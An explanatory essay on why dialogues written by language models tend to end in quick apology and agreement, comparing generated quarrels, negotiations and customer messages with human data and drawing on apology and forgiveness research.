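# Why dialogues written by language models reconcile too easily

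## What an improbably easy reconciliation looks like

When large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are asked to write a quarrel between two people, the quarrel often ends too well. One speaker apologises in full, the other forgives at once, and both leave with a plan. Easy reconciliation here means a generated conflict that ends in apology, acceptance and agreement sooner, or with less difficulty for the speakers, than comparable human conflicts do. This is a practical problem as well as a literary one, because researchers and companies use generated conversations to test and train other models.

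The following invented scene shows the usual signs in six turns. Ruth and Karim share a flat that rents for £1,200 a month, and it is June.

> "You haven't paid your half since February," Ruth said. "I've covered £2,400, and I had to borrow some of it from my sister. I can't keep doing this." Karim put down his bag. "You're right, and I'm so sorry. I should have come to you in March. There's no excuse for putting you in that position." "Thank you for owning that," Ruth said. "I forgive you. Honestly, I think the silence hurt more than the money." "That's completely valid," said Karim. "I was ashamed, and when I feel shame I withdraw from the people who care about me." Ruth nodded. "I hear you, and I could have made it safer for you to talk. What if we sat down on the first of every month and went through the bills together?" "I'd love that," Karim said. "I'll set up a standing order tonight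 and pay back the rest bit by bit. Thank you for being so patient with me."

Ruth's complaint is believable because it includes a sum, a date and a sister. The dialogue becomes improbable when Karim concedes everything in the first two words of his answer. He doesn't question the total, bring up the boiler she never got fixed, or show any irritation at being stopped before he has taken his coat off. Ruth forgives him in the next turn and, without being asked, says the silence hurt more than the money. That reduces her claim from a debt to a hurt feeling, which the two of them can settle in a couple of sentences.

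Karim then explains his own motives as fluently as if he had spent a year in therapy. The vocabulary also sounds like therapy ("valid", "I hear you", "safer for you to talk"). Ruth, who is owed £2,400, takes a share of the blame and proposes the joint plan. Karim accepts it and ends with thanks. Neither of them mentions that if he can set up a standing order tonight, he could presumably have done it in March.

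*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of warning signs for simulated therapy clients to an LLM judge, a language model that scores text. The signs include a client who makes an action plan within one session, repeats the therapist's language, is unrealistically articulate about their own psychology, or accepts every new interpretation with "only token hesitation". In one of the older systems tested, a session ended in repeated thank-yous and goodbyes. Experts who read simulated Japanese counselling sessions for *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) also objected to formulaic endings and to clients who accepted suggestions without qualification. The counselling setting explains some of the vocabulary in these sessions, but the same vocabulary would be out of place in a hallway conversation.

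A judge given a list of the signs may still score them poorly. The judge in *PatientAct* had the list in its prompt, but its scores agreed only loosely with those of raters who had a background in psychology, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.37 across five qualities.

### Three different faults

A reader who calls the flatmates' scene "too nice" might mean that the tone is too warm, that Ruth and Karim agree too early, or that nobody gives anything up to resolve the dispute. All three problems occur together here, which makes them easy to confuse, but small changes to the scene separate them.

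A dialogue can be far too warm without reaching any agreement. Karim could spend thirty turns telling Ruth that she is the best flatmate he has ever had and that he completely understands, while still refusing to pay. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in sales conversations, using 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's automated sales agent and real customers. Chen gave a language model each real conversation up to some point, asked it for the customer's next message, and compared that message with what the customer had written. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share of messages that weighed up a purchase rose from 21.9% to 40.1%. Yet the simulated customers, though too willing to keep talking, committed to buying no more often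 than the real ones.

Now suppose Karim says "Fine. You'll have all of it on Friday," and shuts his door. He has agreed in the second turn, without warmth, to pay £2,400. Whether he agrees too early depends on whether he could plausibly find the money by Friday after paying nothing for four months.

In a last version, the two of them shout for three days, until the landlord discovers a bookkeeping error and cancels the arrears. The tone is harsh and the ending comes late, but nobody has given anything up. Such endings are common in generated stories. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) collected 11,800 stories from OpenAI's model gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. In the typical plot, a protagonist returns home to a small town that has a minor problem, such as a developer who wants to pull down the old buildings, and a community event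 resolves it. Similarly, according to *Is this the real life?* (2024), simulated agents in competitive scenarios could be so agreeable that they reached a deal without actually negotiating.

Anyone who screens such text needs a different check for each of these versions. Counting friendly words would flag the first, and counting turns would flag the second, but only a reader who asks what each person gave up would catch the third.

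### How a model comes to write it

In the first phase of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the resulting model to an author who must work out what the characters want in order to continue the story. Their example comes from a version of Anthropic's Claude with no further training. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and in the model's ending David writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. One chosen example is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model at this stage can write characters who let each other down.

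A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, however. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about governors, calendars and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of requests with suitable answers. This instruction training teaches the model to respond in the expected format.

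The next stage is preference tuning, in which people or other models compare alternative answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Many recent models also go through a stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems, such as math problems. A quarrel has no correct answer to check against, so it is less obvious how that stage affects the way a model writes Ruth and Karim.

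A prompt such as "Write an argument between two flatmates about unpaid rent" sets the subject but leaves open whether Karim has the money, whether he is sorry, and whether Ruth has heard this apology before. The model fills those gaps with whatever its training has made likely. If raters liked courteous and constructive answers, the model may write flatmates who behave that way too.

People generate such conversations for two main purposes. One is user simulation, in which a language model plays the human side of a conversation, usually to test or train another model. τ-bench, a test for AI agents that use software tools, works this way. As Chen points out, its simulated user has a fixed goal and ends the conversation only on reaching it, so it can never decide to give up the goal. The other purpose is synthetic training data, meaning dialogues that developers generate in bulk to train a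 model. Sabour and colleagues name both purposes for their simulated clients, along with practice for novice counsellors. An overly agreeable partner could spoil any of these uses. For example, a mediation program tested only on characters like Karim would look very effective even if it weren't.

### Early observations

People complained about this before anyone measured it carefully. In *Generative Agents* (2023), 25 characters driven by a language model lived for two days in a simulated town. Isabella was planning a Valentine's Day party, and other characters proposed a Shakespearean reading and a professional networking event. Neither fitted her interests, but she "rarely said no", and in time she described herself as very interested in literature. A wife greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day, and often ended the conversation by saying it had been good talking to him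 "as always".

Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Rehearsal*, encountered this problem while using OpenAI's GPT-4 to build a system that lets people practise difficult conversations, such as one with a dissatisfied customer. Across all the practice sessions, they found that the conflicts within any one scenario were "fairly regular" and that the style was prescriptive and formal. They suspected that participants hadn't noticed because each saw only a few conversations.

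The timing is clearer in their technical tests. When they simply asked GPT-4 to play the opponent, it began to offer solutions early, even to a user who had offered none. A variant that only scored how close the conflict was to escalating hardly changed, whatever the user did. The finished system behaved in a way that fell between these two. It used the score and also picked a conflict strategy, such as a threat or an appeal to shared interests, before writing each message.

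Two of the designers then ranked replies from the competing versions without knowing which version had produced each one. On a scale where 1 means always ranked first, plain prompting scored 0.60 over the first three messages and the full system scored 0.58. Over the last three messages, plain prompting scored 0.29 and the full system scored 0.82. The sample was small, at 25 sets of four replies, and the judges were evaluating their own system. Still, the gap suggests that someone who checks only the opening of a generated quarrel may miss the fault.

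Stories showed the same tendency. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared Wikipedia plot summaries of recent films with counterparts that GPT-4 wrote from the same title, genre and opening situation. Annotators trained in English or story analysis marked up 440 of the texts. Plots that decline steadily from good fortune to bad made up 14.6% of the human summaries and 1.3% of GPT-4's. The major setback and the climax also came earlier in GPT-4's versions and took up less of the text.

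In a follow-up interview, one annotator complained that the characters never faced real risk and that conflicts were often "just resolved by 'talking it out'" or by some community effort. The complaint fits Ruth and Karim well, though it is one person's remark, which the researchers reconstructed afterwards. The human-written material in the comparison also came from films, which are usually built around conflict, so the percentages show how much the models' writing differs from drama more than how much it differs from real life.

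GPT-4 could write an unhappy ending when asked, but it rarely wrote one otherwise. When Tian and colleagues asked for particular plot shapes, it produced a rise followed by a sharp fall in 67% of attempts, but a steady decline in only 33%.

*Generative Agents* and *Rehearsal* suggested instruction training as a possible explanation, and Tian and colleagues suggested preference tuning, but none of them tested it. Later work has measured the effect against records of human conversation. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), for example, used role-played disputes.

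### When a quick reconciliation is a fault

Some people do make up in six turns. Karim may have been practising his apology for weeks, and Ruth may be tired, fond of him and mostly relieved, so one scene can't prove that anything went wrong. But if the same prompt produced a hundred scenes and ninety ended this way, the set would be hard to defend as a picture of how flatmates argue about money. Whether the ending changes with the circumstances matters as much as how often it occurs. Ruth might well forgive Karim for forgetting to renew a standing order. If, in another version, he gambled the rent away and she forgives him at the same turn and in the same words, the facts of the quarrel aren't affecting how it goes.

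Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, shows that a simulated user can push back often without doing so in the circumstances that prompt real users to. The study picked out points in real conversations where a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, which was more often than real users did. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, by about as much as people do, but it objected to half of all challenges.

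These users were arguing with a machine, which may be quite unlike arguing with a flatmate. Still, the result fits poorly with the claim that models always give in, and so does a finding in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of simulated therapy clients. In that study, a model working from a prompt alone leaned strongly towards cooperation, while some smaller open models, such as Qwen3-8B, resisted too readily.

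Judging a reconciliation "too easy" therefore requires a comparison with human conversations. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) reports that current simulators of group work show too little disagreement, tension and negotiating pressure. That may well be right, but the study compared simulated groups only with one another, so it doesn't show how much disagreement a real team would have had.

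## Comparing generated disputes with human ones

How easy Ruth and Karim's reconciliation looks depends partly on which human quarrels it is compared with. Recordings of flatmates arguing about unpaid rent would be an ideal baseline, but researchers mostly have to use existing data. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) points out that public transcripts of group conversation come largely from government meetings and debates. Unlike a hallway argument, these have a chairperson. Other researchers have watched couples in a laboratory and families at dinner, paid strangers to act out a dispute, or collected customers' complaints.

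### How people's quarrels run

Psychologists who study couples often describe a conflict by who presses and who pulls away. *The Role of Communication in Romantic Attachment and Relationship Satisfaction* defines demanding as asking for change, criticising or blaming, and withdrawing as staying silent, evading the confrontation or keeping one's distance. One partner may demand while the other withdraws, or both may demand or both withdraw. The few studies that followed couples over time found that those in which one partner demanded and the other withdrew tended to keep doing so.

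Karim says he withdraws when he is ashamed, but he says it in the middle of a full confession. If he really withdrew, he would be late for work, and Ruth would have to bring up the rent again on Thursday. If he has no money, though, leaving the subject alone for an evening may do less harm than a promise he can't keep.

Many disagreements also outlast any one conversation. The best-known figure comes from John Gottman, a psychologist who has studied couples since the 1970s. In *John Gottman on Couples Therapy*, he told Wyatt that his team brought couples back to the laboratory after four years to talk again about the major issue in their marriage. In 69% of cases, they had the same issue and discussed it "in exactly the same way". In the other 31%, they had solved it. The Gottman Institute's *Marriage and Couples* makes the stronger claim that 69% of relationship problems never get resolved,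 because they come from differences in personality.

An issue could still be resolved after four years, though, and the major issue in a marriage is probably more stubborn than most. The figure also counts issues, not conversations. A couple could agree about money every month and be arguing about it again by the next, so the 69% can't be used to estimate how many generated dialogues should end badly. It is more useful for judging a set of dialogues that returns to the same two people. If Ruth and Karim settle the rent in June and it never comes up again, and every other pair in the set settles its disputes just as permanently, the set is probably unrealistic.

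Gottman had also expected to find couples using active listening, in which one partner restates the other's complaint before replying. The people who coded his recordings found no examples. By his account, hardly anyone responds to an attack that way, even in very good marriages, so Ruth's "I hear you" is odd. But the happy couples weren't harsh either. They raised problems gently, joked, and accepted part of what the other said while disputing the rest. A generator that made Karim hostile throughout wouldn't match how these couples argue either.

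Smaller conflicts may lapse without being settled. Vuchinich (1987), in *Starting and stopping spontaneous family conflicts*, studied dinner-table arguments in 52 families who were not in distress. Most of the arguments ended with no resolution, and the chance of another conflict move stayed constant as an argument went on. If that chance is 75%, three more moves will follow on average, whether the family has just started arguing or has been arguing for ten minutes. An argument like this ends when nobody makes another conflict move, without having built towards a climax or a settlement.

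Family arguments don't always stay between two people. *Family Members as Third Parties in Dyadic Family Conflict* (Vuchinich, Emery and Cassidy, 1988) examines what relatives do when they join a dispute between two others. A two-person scene leaves this out.

People can leave a squabble at dinner unresolved more easily than a dispute over a £2,400 debt. Still, these studies give good reason to doubt a set of dialogues in which nearly every quarrel ends in a settlement. They can't show how far a particular model departs from people, because no model has had the same arguments with the same people.

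### A staged quarrel over a jersey

Comparing people and models directly requires giving them the same dispute. Role-play makes this possible because the researchers write the story, know what each side wants, and define how the conversation can end. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) collected role-played disputes from 4,061 participants in more than 75 countries.

One participant plays a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The other plays the seller, who believes the listing was accurate and all sales were final. Each reads a different version of events and learns that the other has posted a damaging review. They argue by text message about the refund, the two reviews, and who, if anyone, should apologise.

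Before they start, each participant divides 100 points among these issues by how much they care about each. The points they win determine a bonus of up to $3, on top of a $3.50 fee. If either side walks away, both get a fixed bonus of $0.70. Financially, walking away makes sense only when the best available deal is worth less than about 23 points. Someone walked away in about 18% of the dialogues between two people.

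In an earlier collection, where pairs of people bargained over camping supplies, only 3.5% of negotiations ended without agreement. Hale and colleagues attribute the gap between this rate and the rate for disputes to the difference between making a deal and settling a dispute. A buyer who dislikes one car dealer can go to another, and showing anger may win a concession because it signals that the buyer has reached their limit. In a dispute, the two sides are already stuck with each other, and anger tends to provoke more anger. The choice of baseline therefore matters, because a generator whose characters always agree would look almost normal compared with the camping negotiations.

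In the human disputes, buyers generally began angrier than sellers. When the dispute ended up abandoned, sellers had responded with anger and buyers had grown angrier, whereas in settled disputes sellers mostly hadn't responded angrily and buyers had calmed down. GPT-4o, a language model, scored the emotions, and Hale and colleagues had no independent human ratings to check its scores against.

The participants were anonymous strangers role-playing one invented quarrel with a few dollars at stake. Anonymity may have made it easier to call someone a thief, but people may also have dropped the matter more easily because the nephew wasn't real, so it's hard to tell which way the setting distorts the result. The rules also prevent anyone from making a final offer or leaving until the pair has exchanged eight messages, so KODIS can't show how many people would have made up in six turns.

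### Pairs of models in the same dispute

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* compared 248 of these human dialogues with 250 simulated by each of four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. One copy of the model played the buyer and another the seller, and they took turns until one accepted an offer or walked away.

Each copy received a personality made of 15 adjectives, three for each of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Adding "very" or "a bit" set the strength. Each copy also had its own priorities among the issues and was told to argue harder for what it valued more. The researchers drew the personalities and priorities so that the models had about the same spread as the people.

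To measure anger, a separate program gave every turn a score between 0 and 1. The scores form a curve, and the area under the curve shows how much anger the dialogue contains. If A(t) is the score at turn t and there are T turns, the area is

(1 / (T − 1)) × Σ ½ [A(t) + A(t + 1)], summed from t = 1 to T − 1.

Dividing by T − 1 keeps a dialogue from scoring higher just for being long. In one of Claude's dialogues, the scores start at 0.93, dip to 0.15 halfway through, climb back to 0.96 and end at 0.10. The area is 0.66, compared with a human average of 0.29. The researchers also compared the shapes of the curves using dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve to fit another before measuring the distance between them. Two quarrels that escalate and calm down in the same way therefore count as similar even if one takes longer.

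A second set of measures concerns what the speakers appeal to. A seller who mentions the buyer's worry about the nephew is appealing to interests. One who cites the no-refund policy is appealing to rights, and one who threatens to post more bad reviews is using power. Other labels cover proposals, concessions, facts and procedure, and a single turn can have several. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels, with 81% accuracy on a sample that people had checked. They had first tried labelling it themselves but disagreed too often, so they marked a model's labels as correct or incorrect instead. Most apologies fell into a leftover category with thanks, so the labels can't show whether a model apologises too readily.

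The researchers then measured how much the mix of labels differed between dialogues, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two human dialogues differed by 0.127 on average. Claude's dialogues differed from the human ones by only 0.018 more than that, and the other three models' dialogues by 0.102 to 0.125 more.

The outcomes fit the idea of easy reconciliation much less closely. The models' anger figures below are the human average plus the gaps that the study reports.

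| | Average rounds | Someone walked away | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3 | 18% | 0.47 |

All four models negotiated for longer than people did and scored higher for anger. Gemini's disputes broke down more than half the time. Claude's had the most anger, yet at most one in 250 ended with someone walking away. A check that flagged dialogues only for a warm tone would have missed Claude's, even though they exceeded the human rate of agreement by more than any other model's.

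The human rate of leaving, 13%, comes from the 248 dialogues in which both participants had complete personality data. The rate for the whole corpus is 18%, which GPT-4.1 mini matches exactly and GPT-4.1 exceeds only slightly. Claude and Gemini are far from both figures.

The anger scores may be unreliable. In the Claude dialogue, the buyer writes "I appreciate you offering to remove your review", asks politely for an apology and gives up the refund. The program gave that message an anger score of 0.87. The score may reflect the buyer's grievance rather than the tone, since both speakers constantly restate their grievances and quote insults from the posted reviews. A few turns later, the buyer thanks the seller for understanding and accepts a deal in which both reviews are removed and the seller apologises. Despite the high score, much of this sounds like Ruth and Karim.

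A longer dispute isn't necessarily more lifelike either. In a GPT-4.1 dialogue that the study also prints, the two sides exchange sixteen messages before one submits a formal offer. The terms are a partial refund, no reviews and no apologies, which the buyer had already proposed in the eleventh message. Most of the rest repeats the same demands in a different order, though this is only one dialogue.

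The study also found that anger rose and fell more similarly across simulated disputes than across human ones. But the disputes generated by Gemini and the two GPT models varied more in length, with standard deviations of 3.1 to 3.9 rounds, compared with 1.6 for human disputes. Only Claude's varied less in length than people's.

### Giving ground early

A second study of the jersey dispute looked more closely at how the speakers responded to each other. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues ran 500 simulations with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They counted a reply as escalation if it brought in a threat, an accusation or an appeal to rules when the previous turn had none, and as de-escalation if it had none of these when the previous turn had at least one.

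People escalated 23% of the time when they had the chance, compared with 42% for GPT-4o mini, 17% for Gemini and 11% for Claude. When the other side was already threatening or citing rules, Claude's speakers replied without doing either 98% of the time, compared with 89% for people and 69% for Gemini's speakers. This helps explain how a dialogue could score so high for anger and still end in a deal, since the speakers kept complaining but hardly ever retaliated.

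The disputes also unfolded in a different order. People tended to begin with the facts, such as what the listing said, before moving on to their needs, proposals and concessions. The models mostly opened with proposals, and their concessions started earlier and continued for longer than people's. Among highly extraverted speakers, concessions made up 8.5% of what people said, 10.9% of what Gemini said, and over 15% of what Claude and GPT-4o mini said. The figures were similar for other personalities. Kwon and colleagues describe this as a sign of "premature accommodating behavior". It is the strongest evidence in either study that models reconcile too easily, and it appeared in dialogues that could run longer than the human ones.

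The main question was whether the personality prompts worked as personality does in people, and mostly they didn't. In all three models, speakers with more agreeable profiles ended up with fewer points, whereas no trait predicted points among people. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, though, and their partners were more likely to accept one. Calling Karim "very agreeable" in a prompt may therefore lower his score more than being agreeable lowers a real person's.

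Both studies gave each speaker separate goals, a reason to insist on them and a way to leave. A bare request for an argument between flatmates includes none of these, so the studies' long disputes don't show that the same models would write a long quarrel from such a request. The tests also cover a single scenario, and Kwon and colleagues didn't check whether small changes in the prompt would alter the results.

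The models are also old, dating from early 2025 or before, and several generations have followed. No one seems to have published a rerun of the jersey dispute with newer ones. *DeEscalWild* (2026) uses newer models for a different kind of conflict, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro plays a police officer and the model under test plays a civilian. According to two LLM judges, additional training for this setting made all five open models more realistic and raised the rate at which the encounters calmed down. This is only a hint that the original versions were too hard to calm, the opposite of Karim's problem, because a judge's realism score doesn't measure how real encounters end.

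### Real arguments and complaints

The two remaining comparisons use disputes between people who weren't paid to argue. The older, *What you say or how you say it?* (D'Costa, Rowbotham and Hu, 2024), compares 1,200 conflicts written by GPT-4 with 12,630 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers counted a Reddit discussion as constructive if someone changed their mind and as destructive if it descended into personal attacks. They told GPT-4 in the prompt how each conflict should end, so their data can't show whether it would otherwise have reconciled the speakers too early.

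Researchers tested whether a program could distinguish the two kinds of outcome by how people expressed themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 for GPT-4's conflicts and 0.88 for Reddit's. Politeness and emotion were the best clues in GPT-4's conflicts. On Reddit, turn-taking and whether someone dominated the discussion also helped, but GPT-4's speakers alternated so regularly that these features were of no use. The higher score suggests that GPT-4 made its outcomes more obvious than real ones, although a model told to write a constructive conflict is likely to make it sound constructive.

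*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about tone. (This is not the Chen who wrote the matchmaking study.) The researchers collected three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, received a user's profile and history and had to predict what that person did next. In some tasks, they had to predict the user's next message to customer service.

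The real customers were blunter and more often strongly negative. They typically used words like "Refund", "Fake", "Broken" and "Hurry up". The simulated customers preferred "Could you", "I would like" and "May I ask", and their tone was mostly neutral or positive. They also hedged more, avoided blame more and did more to protect the other person's dignity. If Ruth wrote like a real Kuaishou customer, she might leave out her feelings about the silence and just ask where the money was.

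The real gap may be even larger, because Chen and colleagues removed interactions that a model had flagged as harmful, such as hate speech, before the comparison. But they also ran the models at a low temperature, which makes a model stick closely to its most likely wording. That could have made the simulated customers sound more alike and more conventional than they would at the settings used for the jersey dispute. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the emotional tone.

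The same study compared how much each person's behaviour varied over time with how much people differed from one another. The ratio of the first to the second was about 0.29 for real users and roughly 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so knowing which person a model was imitating helped much less in predicting what it would do. The calculation used actions such as likes and shares rather than quarrels, but the result is consistent with the finding that anger took a more uniform course in the simulated jersey disputes.

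### Which faults the comparisons establish

Good evidence shows that models of late 2025 write too warmly when they predict a customer's next message, but this finding does not extend to every generated conflict. In the jersey dispute, the program scored the models as angrier than people. It may have misread some polite complaints, but GPT-4.1's buyer and seller were not friendly.

Whether models agree too early depends on the model and the measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a deal far more often than people did, and Gemini 2.0 Flash far less often. Both made concessions earlier than people, but neither finished sooner. The two GPT-4.1 models broke off at rates fairly close to the human rate, so this evidence doesn't support the claim that they always reconcile. These comparisons also can't show whether real customers would have stayed in the conversation, which would require a test that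 includes customers who leave.

None of the comparisons shows that generated conflicts end without anyone giving something up. The jersey dispute can't reveal that fault, because its rules don't allow a discovery that removes the conflict, such as a landlord finding a bookkeeping error. Someone has to yield on the refund, a review or an apology, or else walk away. The customer-service study covers only the next message, and D'Costa and colleagues assigned the endings. A fair test would have current models write whole quarrels with no prescribed ending, then compare what each speaker gave up with what people gave up in similar disputes.

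## Checking the apologies and the answers to them

The buyer and seller in the jersey dispute bargain over apologies as well as money, since one side values an apology and the other finds it hard to give. Karim apologizes in his first sentence, without bargaining. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users react to apologies from chatbots, similarly notes that people often struggle to apologize while chatbots don't. To judge whether a generated apology comes too easily, it helps to know what apologies do between people and when they fail.

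### What people put into an apology

*An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (Lewicki, Polin and Lount, 2016) showed people six components of an apology, both one at a time and in combination. *Apologies and Their Effectiveness in Repairing Trust* (Lewicki, 2020) lists them as expressing regret, explaining the offence, acknowledging responsibility, promising not to repeat it, offering repair and requesting forgiveness. Apologies with more components worked better, and some components mattered more than others. The most important are responsibility, explanation and repair, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*.

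Other researchers rank them differently. *When saying sorry may not help* cites several studies in which remorse increased forgiveness the most. Alison Wood Brooks, whose work the Association for Psychological Science also describes, found that promises of better behaviour helped and explanations didn't. In her example, a parole board wants to hear about a drunk driver's twice-weekly AA meetings, not about how exhausted he was when he drove. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as an explanation. Ruth would learn more about when her money might arrive if Karim said that his employer had cut his shifts than if he said that he had been under a lot of stress.

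Lewicki says that an apology does far less in the short term after lying or cheating than after an honest mistake. *Promises and Lies* (2014) describes an experiment in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation of having filed an incorrect tax return. They trusted her more if she apologised when accused of incompetence, but more if she denied the accusation when it was of dishonesty. A character accused of cheating therefore has a motive to deny it, and a set of dialogues in which every such character confesses is missing a response that can serve people better.

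### Why a cost makes an apology more credible

Ruth can't see whether Karim is sorry or just wants to keep a flatmate who pays his rent. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, treat this as a signalling problem. An offender who values the relationship and one who would happily repeat the offence can both say "I'm sorry", so the victim can't tell them apart by their words. A sacrifice can distinguish them if only the offender who values the relationship would find it worth making.

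Let g be what the offender gained from the offence, a the cost of the apology, and c what a cooperative offender gains from each later round of getting along. If w is the chance that each round leads to another, the expected number of later rounds is w / (1 − w). The cost separates the two kinds of offender when

g < a < c × w / (1 − w).

Suppose that Karim has gained £2,400, that sharing with Ruth saves him £300 a month over living alone, and that each month the arrangement has a 90% chance of lasting another. He can then expect nine more months, worth £2,700 to him. Paying Ruth back at once with £100 on top would cost him £2,500, which makes sense only if he wants to stay and doesn't plan to stop paying again. But if the chance is only 50%, he can expect one more month, worth £300. An apology expensive enough to convince her would then cost him more than he would gain by staying.

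Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested the idea on students in Japan. In their first experiment, participants imagined that a friend had returned a borrowed electronic dictionary too late for their homework. They found the friend's apology more sincere if the friend also treated them to lunch. The lunch itself may have swayed them, so the next experiment used costs that didn't benefit the victim, such as buying a new plane ticket to come and apologise sooner. These apologies also seemed more sincere.

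In the last experiment, 42 students were each told that a partner, who was actually fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen in a small game. All received the same handwritten message, "I am sorry but I had no choice". Half believed that sending it had been free, and half that the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it. The students could then send a complaint. Seven of the 21 who received the free apology did, compared with one of the 21 who received the paid one. That one student added a note saying that the partner wouldn't really pay.

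Ohtsubo and Watanabe acknowledge that an apology can seem sincere without earning forgiveness. They reason that a free apology may be enough when the relationship is valuable and another offence would do the victim little harm. Earlier experiments with repeated games disagreed about how much free apologies help, though in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) found that they helped a little and that costly ones helped more. The title of a later study by Ohtsubo and Higuchi states its finding: *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*.

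Outside the laboratory, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, ran an experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology included a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies, particularly repeated ones, did worse than no apology. Ruth is Karim's flatmate, not his customer, but she would probably also value his third apology less than his first.

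### When forgiveness follows

Apologies generally help. *The Road to Forgiveness* (Fehr, Gelfand and Nag, 2010) combined 175 studies with 26,006 participants and found a correlation of 0.42 between apology and forgiveness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Perceived intent had a slightly stronger correlation with forgiveness, at −0.49, meaning that people forgave less when they thought the offender had acted on purpose. What Karim did with the rent should therefore affect Ruth's answer at least as much as how well he apologises. *Revisiting the Power of Apology* (2025), an analysis of 87 articles, also found that apologies promote forgiveness, though how much depends on the relationship and the offence.

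*Conciliatory gestures promote forgiveness and reduce anger in humans* suggests why apologies can lead to forgiveness. The researchers followed 337 people who had recently been harmed by a friend, partner or other close contact. After an apology or an offer of compensation, victims tended to value the relationship more and to think another offence less likely, and both changes appeared to speed up forgiveness. Someone writing or checking a dialogue can look for either reason to forgive in the hearer's situation.

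An apology can also come too soon. In *Better late than early*, Frantz and Bennigson (2005) asked students about real and imagined conflicts. Victims were more satisfied when the apology came later, because they felt the other person had heard and understood them. Karim apologizes months after he missed the first payment in February, but only seconds after Ruth raises the subject, before she has said what the four months were like.

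The John Templeton Foundation (2020) distinguishes the decision to forgive, which can happen at once, from emotional forgiveness, in which resentment usually fades gradually. Ruth can mean "I forgive you" and still be short with Karim on Thursday. Reconciliation is different from both, and *Why did I say sorry?* defines it as the return of the relationship to a working state. Ruth might forgive Karim completely and still look for another flatmate.

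Most people would probably expect Karim's apology to please Ruth more than it would. The Association for Psychological Science cites work by De Cremer and colleagues showing that people react less positively to an apology than they predict. Studies that ask participants to imagine an apology, including two of Ohtsubo and Watanabe's three experiments, may therefore overstate how much apologies achieve.

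### Five questions for a generated apology

This research suggests five questions to ask about any apology in a generated dialogue:

1. Who was at fault, and is that the person apologising?
2. Does the apology name the wrong?
3. Does it cost the speaker anything?
4. Does the hearer have a reason to accept it at that point?
5. Does anyone behave differently afterwards?

Karim was at fault, at least on the facts in the scene, and he apologises. But Ruth then takes a share of the blame for not making it "safer" for him to talk, though nothing in the scene suggests that she had made it unsafe.

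Karim apologizes for his silence, saying he should have come to her in March. He never admits that he didn't pay. His explanation is also about why he kept quiet, and it leaves out where the money went.

He gives up almost nothing by apologising that evening. The standing order covers future rent, which he owes anyway, and he offers to repay the arrears "bit by bit", without naming an amount or a date. At £50 a month, repayment would take four years.

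Ruth's reason to accept the apology is the weakest part. When she forgives him, he has expressed regret and admitted responsibility. He explains himself and offers repayment only afterwards, too late to influence her decision. She may be fond of him or unable to afford the flat alone, but neither is in the scene.

The last question has no answer, because the scene ends that night. A reader would need to see the first of July.

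A program that counted the components of an apology would miss most of this and give Karim nearly full marks. Over his three turns, he expresses regret, takes responsibility, explains himself, offers repair and more or less promises to do better. He leaves out only the request for forgiveness, and Ruth forgives him without being asked.

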